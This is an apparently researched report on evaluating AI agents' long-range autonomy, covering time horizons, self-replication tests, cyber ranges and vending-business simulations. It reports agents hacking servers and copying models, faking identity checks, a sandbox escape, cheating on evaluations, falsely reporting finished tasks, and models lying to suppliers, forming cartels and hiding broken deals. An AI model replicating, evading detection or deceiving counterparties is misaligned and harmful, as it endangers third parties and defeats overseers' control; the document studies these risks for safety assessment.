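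Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Both the half-life model and a standard logistic curve have trouble fitting this pattern. With a half-life of ten minutes, for example, an agent's success rate should drop from 87% to 13% over that range. The simplest explanation is that human time is a poor guide to difficulty for those tasks. Fithian gets better predictions by allowing a more flexible relation between time and difficulty.

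The half-life model seems good enough for a quick estimate when a task is a third or twice as long as the measured horizon. Neither it nor the logistic curve is reliable for a task 20 times as long.

### Small errors over many steps

Task horizons may have grown so quickly because small gains in per-step accuracy compound over long tasks. If each step works with probability *p*, an agent has an even chance of finishing a chain of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5%, and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of half a percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, can therefore double the length of task an agent can complete. This fits the observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to have trouble stringing actions together more than they lacked the skills for single steps.

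The calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models the knowledge and plan a task required, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. According to the summary in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors made later errors more likely in models that answered without first reasoning in writing. When the model Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy was still relatively stable at the hundredth turn.

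If one error makes others more likely, the hazard rises during a run, and long tasks are harder than the half-life model implies. Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect, which METR's horizons already include because METR scores only the final result. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, and recommends that evaluators count these as well as the errors it repairs. A 50% horizon combines all of these effects, so two agents could have the same horizon even though one rarely makes mistakes and the other makes many and fixes most of them. The second agent might do much worse where a single mistake sets off an alarm.

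### Software tasks with checkable answers

Critics of time horizons object that METR tests mostly software work. METR agrees, and says a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. When it studied other fields, it found very different horizons but similar exponential growth in them.

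The cross-domain evidence is weaker than the original because METR had to rely on other people's benchmarks. Many of these have only a published overall score, which isn't enough to work out both the horizon and the slope, so METR assumed the average slope from its own tasks. It also excluded benchmarks from the main analysis if the time a task takes humans hardly predicted success, reasoning that a horizon would then mean little. This rule is reasonable, but it limits the results to fields where the method works, and in some kinds of work an agent may not have a time horizon.

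METR's task suite focuses on software, but this is less of a drawback for judging the risk of an autonomous cyberattack than for making forecasts about jobs, because the suite includes cybersecurity tasks. The suite is much less useful for judging the risk of fraud or extortion.

A more damaging criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy, which METR largely concedes. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal data suggests the effect is very large. According to Faisal, the horizons for real work at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Critics of the comparison replied that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make any agent's horizon look shorter. They also suggested that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, might be far ahead.

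Other results also suggest that models are better at checkable tasks than at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capability.

The judgement tasks that METR added in November were partly a response to this criticism. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing new evaluations in a year, though they still hadn't produced a useful one. That looks like progress, but it isn't yet enough to estimate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

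### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The horizons of the best models have often depended on a handful of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, where METR had just 14 tasks. Each task made up 7% of that range, so a model that happened to be good at two or three of them could look like a large advance. A developer could also, intentionally or not, raise its model's horizon considerably by training on a few similar kinds of task.

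METR has responded mainly by adding more tasks. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates the result. But adding tasks slightly changes what the horizon measures. METR acknowledged this when it enlarged the suite in January, but thought the improvement was worth it.

The human times could be too short or too long. METR leaves out failed attempts, so if one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, it counts as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler calculated that taking the failures into account would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. But METR also times people who are new to the task, who take longer than an expert would in an ordinary job, and this overstates models' horizons. It is unknown how far these two errors cancel out.

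ErnestScribbler also identified one possible error that could change the estimated growth rate. If METR tended to give the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they really do. Only METR has the data to settle this.

Fithian finds fairly good evidence that horizons measure something real. Human time predicts difficulty for AI systems well across the range of tasks, except between two and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. METR's formula also makes no use of release dates, so the method could not have produced the exponential growth by itself. Fithian's improved statistics change some of the horizons but give no reason to doubt the growth.

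### What a horizon implies about harmful action

The agents METR tests get no help once a run has started, so time horizons measure a kind of undirected work. But the tasks have precise goals and no opponents. A work-week horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can carry out a long technical job, but only weak evidence that it could keep operating for a week in a hostile network.

How reliable an agent has to be depends on who is using it and for what. A criminal with many possible victims can tolerate many failures. If an attack is a 40-hour task and the agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, the criminal would need to try 36 targets under the half-life model to have a 90% chance of at least one success, or nine under the logistic curve. The 50% horizon makes this agent look safer than it is, because the criminal could still feasibly carry out an attack four times as long as the horizon.

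The criminal would do best to attack different targets rather than the same one repeatedly. GPT-5 always failed a third of the tasks, and more attempts at those would have achieved nothing. But attacking many targets would give defenders more chances to notice the campaign.

One bad mistake could expose a model that tries to deceive its own developer, so its 99% horizon would matter more than its 50% horizon. Even if its 50% horizon were 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes under the half-life model and 12 minutes under the logistic curve. This is mildly reassuring about plots that need weeks of flawless work. It would be much less reassuring if most mistakes went unnoticed, and METR's scores don't distinguish mistakes that would alert somebody from those that would only waste time.

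Agents that pay for their own servers might not need a long time horizon. A month of small freelance jobs or routine frauds is a short task repeated many times, like METR's 1,000 maths problems. An agent with a horizon of a few hours could keep such a business going as long as nothing important changed. If a hosting company's fraud team began to investigate, the agent would need a much longer horizon, because each move would depend on the previous ones.

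## How are self-maintenance and replication tested?

Since 2023, researchers have designed tasks to test whether an agent can open an account with a hosting company, start a copy of itself there, and restart the copy after somebody switches it off. An agent's time horizon doesn't show whether it can do these things. For the first two years, nearly all the tests covered separate parts of the process. In 2026, two groups tested whether agents could spread from machine to machine on small networks, and some of the agents succeeded.

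### Early tests and partial credit

The group that became METR wrote the first well-known set of tasks. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks relevant to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Some were easy, such as searching a computer's files for a password. Harder ones included phishing a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made partial progress on some others. The researchers warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

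A pass rate is not very informative when agents fail nearly every task, because an agent that fails at the last step scores the same zero as one that never gets started. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore divided each of their "self-proliferation" tasks into milestones and gave partial credit. If an agent failed a milestone, they put it in the position it would have reached by succeeding and let it continue. The Gemini 1.0 models passed some milestones, and the researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

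Scoring milestones can reveal an ability that scoring only completed tasks would miss. If a task has five milestones and an agent passes each one 60% of the time, it would complete the whole task about 8% of the time, so ten attempts would often produce no successes. But milestones follow the route the researchers expected, and an agent that found a different one might get no credit for it.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (2024) reported that the model completed some substeps of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) tasks but scored 0% over 100 trials on the full tasks. With only 100 trials, the true success rate could still be about 3%. A rate that low would hardly matter for an office assistant, but it could matter for a program that can retry all day, because it needs to succeed only once.

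### Had open models already replicated themselves?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced that two open-weight models had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They gave each model a scaffold and told it to copy itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in nine. Air and colleagues report that the Fudan team later got a 70% success rate from a smaller Qwen model.

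These were real copies, and the agents adjusted when they ran into errors. But they already had access to the machine and to their own files, so they only had to complete about 30 steps of routine command-line work. The copies didn't have to pay for servers, pass identity checks or survive attempts to delete them. The Fudan test left out most of what makes replication hard, which is the main reason Qwen scored 90% within a few months of GPT-4o's 0%. The result shows that a model can easily copy itself on a machine that somebody has prepared, but the test didn't measure whether it could survive unaided.

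### RepliBench

The most thorough test of the separate abilities is the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025). The institute used a form of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work back from an accident to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. Here the "accident" was an AI system replicating in the wild. The institute concluded that an agent would need four abilities:

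- Obtaining weights: getting its own weights out of a controlled environment. In one family of tasks, the agent must move a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength.
- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power to run new copies. The tasks include signing up for a cloud account and fooling a simple identity check with a fabricated photo ID and matching selfie.
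- Replicating onto compute: deploying itself on new machines. The hardest version asks for a copy that can then do the same task itself.
- Persistence: keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for long periods. One family requires the agent to build a system for controlling a network of machines.

The institute divided these into 20 task families with 86 tasks and ran seven frontier models on them in a sandbox, with simulated payment processors and cloud companies where possible. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest variant of each family was counted.

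Those scores can be much higher than a model's success rate on a single attempt. A model can reach a pass@10 of 50% while succeeding on under 7% of its attempts. Suppose a replicator had to complete four such steps, one for each ability. With ten tries at each step, it would complete all four about once in 16. With only one try at each, it would succeed about once in 50,000. Not every step allows ten tries. A program that fails to install can be installed again, but a bank that has received nine fake IDs will probably be suspicious of a tenth.

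Models did best where the interface was well defined. They could navigate hosting companies' websites, choose suitably sized servers and handle cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, often because they tried to draw an ID card with simple graphics code. They also struggled to get model weights past more realistic defences and to set up copies that would keep running.

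Models may have failed some of the tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute saw models report finishing a task without taking any action, skip a subtask that looked ethically dubious, or refuse after identifying the environment as a simulation.

The AI Security Institute found much the same pattern among the five best models by the third quarter of 2025. They were good at getting computing power and money but weak at installing copies and keeping access to them. Progress was much faster on the institute's self-replication evaluations, which use tasks it describes as simplified. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows success on these evaluations rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

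### From separate steps to a working copy

Air and colleagues tested the steps in one continuous run. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its scaffold there, and get the copy to answer requests, and then they did not intervene. They counted a run as a success if the copy responded, whether or not it could make another copy.

| Model | Release | Successes in runs without a refusal | Successes in all runs |
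|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open weights | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
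| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The third column is the better guide to what a model can do, and the fourth to what a person would get by simply asking. The two figures for GPT-5.4 are far apart because it refused more than half the time.

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within nine months, but the targets were easy. Each server had a single, fairly simple weakness of a common kind and no further defences. The Claude and GPT models couldn't access their own weights, which are stored on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but the copy of Qwen it installed would succeed only 19% of the time at the same job. Because the copies would be worse at replicating than the original model, the result is much less alarming than the 81% rate alone.

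The researchers also tested later generations of Qwen3.5-122B, which had copied itself. They started each generation from a successful copy and gave it a server with a different weakness. The success rate was 9% in the second round and 6% in the third. Multiplying the success rates from all three rounds gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unbroken chain of three copies, if the agent had one independent try at each. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain on rented machines on three continents, in two hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers stopped it after the third copy. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

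Antoine Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026). A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The description is fair, but the planner makes a considerable difference because an ordinary worm has only its built-in methods and stops when they no longer work. These agents had no information about the later servers and worked out a way into each.

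### Cheap devices instead of data centres

The models in that experiment needed a powerful chip. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a replicator could run on household electronics. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. They divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, so an agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to set up its next machine would need about three days.

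In a separate test, they put an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices and told it to spread to the rest. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that it reached seven in the other trial and that it installed a different model, with only 8 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman found that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they combine them, so the installed copies probably couldn't have spread across the devices as GLM-5.2 did. Four successes in five trials are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

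Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes three objections from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system: the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no password.

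The first two objections mostly concern propensity, meaning whether an agent would spread on its own initiative. A criminal would also launch the agent and tell it to spread, and OpenAI's definition of ARA includes models that act on instruction. The missing password is a stronger objection, because gaining access to a server is one of the steps in replication. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that it makes their results an upper bound and, as Saxton reports, write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Air and colleagues required their agents to break in, but the servers had the right chips and no defences. Each experiment covers part of what the other left out, which suggests that one agent might be able to do what was shown in both, but nobody has demonstrated this.

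### What still limits the models of 2026

Installing a working copy on a new machine was one of AI models' main weaknesses in 2025, but it no longer seems to be. Besides GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, a 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of the nine types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so obtaining its weights is no obstacle to replication. The strongest closed models would first have to obtain their own weights, and there is little public evidence on how well they would do this against realistic defences. Air and colleagues mention an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped from a sandbox, but the model didn't move any weights. OpenAI's capabilities assessment of GPT-6 Astra doesn't resolve the question either, because it covers only the Tracked Categories.

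Identity checks may no longer be a barrier, though Bengio and colleagues counted them as one in February 2026. The AI Security Institute was testing a simple system, and it had expected scores on its identity test to improve substantially as image generators got better. Real checks vary widely, and an agent can look for the company with the least careful ones.

Persistence has the least evidence behind it. The chain across three continents lasted under three hours, and Zhou and Freeman's network had only eight machines. An agent that rents its servers might have to run for ten days before it could afford a replacement, as in the earlier invented example. We can't infer that a model able to install a copy in 40 minutes could keep that copy running for ten days.

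### Why the parts don't add up to the whole

The AI Security Institute concludes from RepliBench that a model probably can't replicate autonomously if it can't do every component task, and that it still might not be able to even if it can do them all.

One reason is that failures compound over a chain of steps, as they do in any long task. Another is that test designers give an agent a clean start on each component, with the necessary information in the instructions. In a real chain, the agent has to carry that information over from the previous step and deal with any problems it created there. Multiplying the component scores would not account for this added difficulty.

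Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target server in 64% of runs without a refusal. It then had to hand over to a second agent that would do the copying, and that agent found the model's files in only 26% of runs. After finding them, it usually succeeded, for an overall success rate of 19%. The biggest loss came at the handover, which is neither hacking nor copying and which a list of component skills could easily omit.

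Component scores can also rank models in the wrong order. Qwen3.6-35B took control of the server in 81% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 58%, so a test of hacking alone would have ranked Qwen3.6-35B as more dangerous. But Qwen3.6-35B produced a working copy in 13% of runs, compared with 33% for Qwen3.6-27B.

An agent that fails one component may still complete the whole chain by another route, so the institute's conclusion holds only if its account of how replication works is complete. An agent that can't pass an identity check might hack a server, find a human accomplice, or settle for TV boxes. Some of the agents that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. If an agent has a 20% chance with each of three independent routes to a server, it has a 49% chance of finding at least one that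 works, but a test of a single route would show only the 20%.

A model's failure at one component is also reassuring only for a short time. A safety argument written in May 2025 might have relied on Opus 4's 6% success rate at producing a copy, but that argument would have needed replacing by February 2026.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they set out to measure and whether the results would carry over to the real world. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two replication studies they reviewed had conflicting results. Their review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models in the table above. They also point out that, for the most dangerous abilities,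 responsible researchers may never be able to run a highly realistic test.

### Does any test measure adaptation?

Most of these tests measure replication and test adaptation only slightly. For example, RepliBench's task of building a control system supplies a fixed specification, so nothing changes while the agent works. The agents that spread across three continents faced a different weakness on each server, and the 9-billion-parameter model had to cope with unfamiliar hardware. In both cases the agent had to solve a new problem, but the problem didn't change while the agent was working on it.

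Two studies come closer by putting agents in charge of a service that has to stay up. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents worked in realistic cloud environments where starting more copies of themselves was one way to do the job. According to Air and colleagues' summary, over half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. Models with identical success rates at replication could still carry very different levels of risk. For example, one agent might add two copies when traffic rises and then stop, while an equally capable one keeps adding them.

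*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds an automated process that periodically scales down the agent's services to reclaim resources, and tests whether the agent replicates itself in response. In the earlier experiment, an agent could keep the service available by expanding it in place. The new scenario comes closest of these to testing whether an agent can survive shutdown, but the process follows a fixed routine, so an agent that learned its timing could work around it.

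Zhou and Freeman found evidence of adaptation when they let small models leave notes for the copies that came after them. In the first generation, 45% of attempts to set up a model succeeded, and in later generations up to 84% did, as Nolan reports. The weights hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the notes. It is uncertain how far the improvement would carry over to other devices, because a note about which software works on a particular TV box is useless on an oven. Still, the notes are an inherited difference that makes later copies better at spreading, which the argument about natural selection among AI systems requires. A test of a fresh copy with no notes from its predecessors could therefore underestimate what the same model would manage after a few generations.

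## What do long simulated operations and businesses show?

An agent can copy itself onto a new server in under an hour, but attacking a company or running a business takes far longer. To test whether agents can complete these longer tasks, researchers have built simulations in which an agent handles the whole task, either attacking a company's network or running a shop. In a few experiments, agents ran real shops instead of simulated ones.

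### Attacking an emulated company

OpenAI's only example of what long-range autonomy would make possible is a cyberattack, so cyber ranges are the closest thing to a direct test of the category. OpenAI's range had 15 scenarios in February 2026. In each one, the agent receives an abstract goal and has to make a plan, find weaknesses in an emulated network, and combine them to reach the goal. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. The networks had no active defenders and little background noise.

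One of the new passes is more informative about long-range autonomy than the others. The attack was fairly simple, but the agent's connection to the machine it was controlling kept failing, so it had to repeatedly test which channels still worked, wait, and try again. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had seen do this reliably, and interprets this as a sign that the model had become better at recovering from setbacks.

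GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month later, passed 11 scenarios, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Like GPT-5.3-Codex, it failed the scenario that locks out agents for setting off too many alarms. In its published assessment of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI relied on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, trials by its own experts, and outside testers, but did not use the range.

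### One success in 16 attempts

A pass on OpenAI's range requires only one success in 16 attempts. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts, independently each time, its pass@k is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds only 10% of the time will pass about 81% of the time.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing a scenario (16 attempts) | Average number of scenarios passed, out of 15 |
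|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 56% | 8.4 |
| 10% | 81% | 12.2 |
| 25% | 99% | 14.8 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 15.0 |

A model with a 10% success rate in every scenario would therefore pass about 12 of the 15, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex. One with a 5% success rate would pass about eight, the same as GPT-5.2-Codex. With only one attempt per scenario, the first model would pass an average of 1.5 scenarios and the second 0.75. The real models probably succeeded almost every time in some scenarios and never in others, but their pass counts alone can't rule out such low rates in every scenario.

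This scoring suits a company that wants an upper limit on what a model can do, because an attacker may need only one success. But the limit is loose, because a model that fails all 16 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

A pass is much weaker evidence of reliability. In a hypothetical example, each of an agent's attempts to break into a system has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 30% chance of alerting the owner, who then locks the agent out permanently. If the agent keeps trying until it gets in or is locked out, its chance of getting in is about 27%.

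### CyScenarioBench

In February, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of multi-stage operations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system cards report that later models did much better.

| Model | Challenges solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 of 11 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 10 | 27% |
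| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking's results are a good illustration of the difference between capability and reliability. It solved nearly half of the challenges at least once, but only about one attempt in nine succeeded. If each challenge had the same number of attempts, it succeeded about 24% of the time on the five it could solve at all. The equivalent figure for Astra is about 66%. The share of challenges solved at least once doubled between the two models, while the average success rate rose more than fivefold, so a count of passes would have hidden most of the improvement. (The number of challenges changed from 11 to 10 in between, which makes the comparison slightly rough.)

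The two tests also gave opposite rankings of two models in early 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by one scenario on OpenAI's range, which could easily be chance. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five challenges and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none. Perhaps CyScenarioBench depends more on the planning and recovery that long-range autonomy requires. The scaffold may also have mattered, since GPT-5.3-Codex was prone to giving up or asking for hints in Irregular's other exercises.

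Astra's 59% is a large change in seven months, and it weakens any safety argument that assumes models can't complete an operation. Still, no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded in Irregular's tests. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's trials, in which Astra broke into a hardened browser and, within 12 hours, gained higher access rights on a hardened operating system. Internet access may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular's tests had no public internet access.

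### Thirty-two steps to a full takeover

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built cyber ranges in which the attacker starts with access to the network. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack.

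A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that this version was the first to complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It succeeded there in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Under OpenAI's scoring rule, GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview would all have counted equally as passing The Last Ones.

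A small gain in skill is enough to explain the rise from three successes to six. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that completed each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the later version was better at this range, though its success on Cooling Tower suggests that it was.

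These scores may understate what an attacker with a large budget could achieve. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. On the other hand, AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so testers need to check how a model reached its goal before they count a success.

AISI also found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this didn't predict how soon open models would match the more recent gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But if the gap stayed that short, within months of the first closed model completing The Last Ones, anyone could run an open model that also completes it, without a developer monitoring its use.

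AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no range score for Astra. The newest figures for Astra on whole operations are therefore Irregular's.

A range can also fail to contain its agents. While comparing two ranges across seven models and 122 runs, the AI Security Institute found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

### A year in the vending business

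In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, chose this business because each task is simple, so a model that fails has probably lost track of what it was doing. The Decoder reports that a run takes about 2,000 interactions and 25 million tokens, over five to ten hours of real time.

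Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into long digressions from which they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided it had closed the business, mistook the continuing $2 fee for a crime, and tried to report it to the FBI.

The agents seem to have failed because they formed a false belief, such as that a delivery had already arrived, and then interpreted everything that followed as if it were true. Running out of memory does not seem to explain the failures. A long run overflows a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when the window filled up and when an agent broke down.

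Andon Labs made the second version, Vending-Bench 2, messier. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the score as the agent's money after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens, but it can see only 69,000 at a time. That is roughly a thousandth of its work, so it has to rely on notes and reminders for the rest.

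Vending-Bench 2 is a long test by the standards of the field. According to a slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), it runs for 2,000 turns, while the other benchmarks listed, including difficult cyber and science tasks, run for 175 or fewer.

The best models of 2026 mostly avoid the old breakdowns. They use their tools consistently throughout the year and find suppliers with low prices. GPT-5.3-Codex finished with $5,940 on average, GPT-5.4 with $6,144 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with $7,204. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000. Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

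Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that. Staying coherent for a year is evidently much easier than running the business well. Opus 5's profit was about $29 a day, almost exactly what each copy earned in the earlier invented example of a population of agents that pays for its own servers. The match is a coincidence, and Opus 5's customers were simulated, but its profit suggests that even a mediocre business could earn enough for an agent to survive if computing power were cheap.

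### Real shops and real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, while people did the physical work. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. During that month it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, according to Anthropic's account of the project's second phase (*Project Vend*, 2025).

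The agent's false belief that it was human resembles the breakdowns in the simulation. The tungsten cube sales were a different kind of failure, because the agent knew what it was selling and to whom but gave in to people who kept asking. The original Vending-Bench had no customers who persistently tried to trick the agent, whereas the office had many AI researchers who did.

A kiosk in a newspaper's office did even worse. Futurism reports that one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Adding a supervisor isn't enough if the supervisor is an agent with similar weaknesses.

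Anthropic's shop became profitable in its second phase, with newer models and better tools. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the law and manipulation by humans remained serious obstacles. The title refers to conversations between Claudius and an AI chief executive, which sometimes drifted into spiritual matters overnight. Such aimless loops only waste money in a shop, but they would seriously handicap an agent trying to run an operation in secret.

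The tools and the models improved at the same time, so the profit doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. Separating the two effects matters less for the risk of misuse, because criminals can build tools too.

Real deployments have grown quickly. By August 2025, six different models had run Andon Labs' seven vending machines, which had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Less than a year later, the project had expanded into AI-run stores and cafes, Lichtenberg reported in Fortune (*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). A shop that stays open for months is stronger evidence of persistence than any simulated year, but only if people aren't quietly fixing the agent's mistakes, and the sales figures don't show whether they are.

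### Earning more by behaving worse

As agents stopped breaking down, testers started noticing that some acted dishonestly. Agents in Vending-Bench are instructed to make as much money as they can, and Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview deceived others and sought power over them to earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company found no run in which Opus 4.8 did either, and that the model joined fewer price cartels but also earned less.

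The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

Opus 5 went further in the Arena, a version of the test in which several models compete. TechFeed reports that it broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't disclose this for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. It ignored complaints that deserved refunds. It also went into wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors discounts if they followed its retail prices.

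Five days before Andon Labs published this, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic measured behaviour in standard audits, whereas the Arena tests a model under months of simulated commercial pressure with a single goal. A model may behave well in most short conversations and still become dishonest when dishonesty is profitable and nobody objects.

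One possible defence is that the models knew they were in a simulation and treated it as a game, as an honest person might bluff at poker. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell simulations from real business. That seems right, but the same uncertainty means we can't assume that a model would behave as badly with real suppliers.

The dishonesty also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a higher balance might mean that an agent plans better or that it is more willing to lie to suppliers. But dishonesty isn't always the best strategy. Sol narrowly won the Arena, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, despite breaking far fewer agreements.

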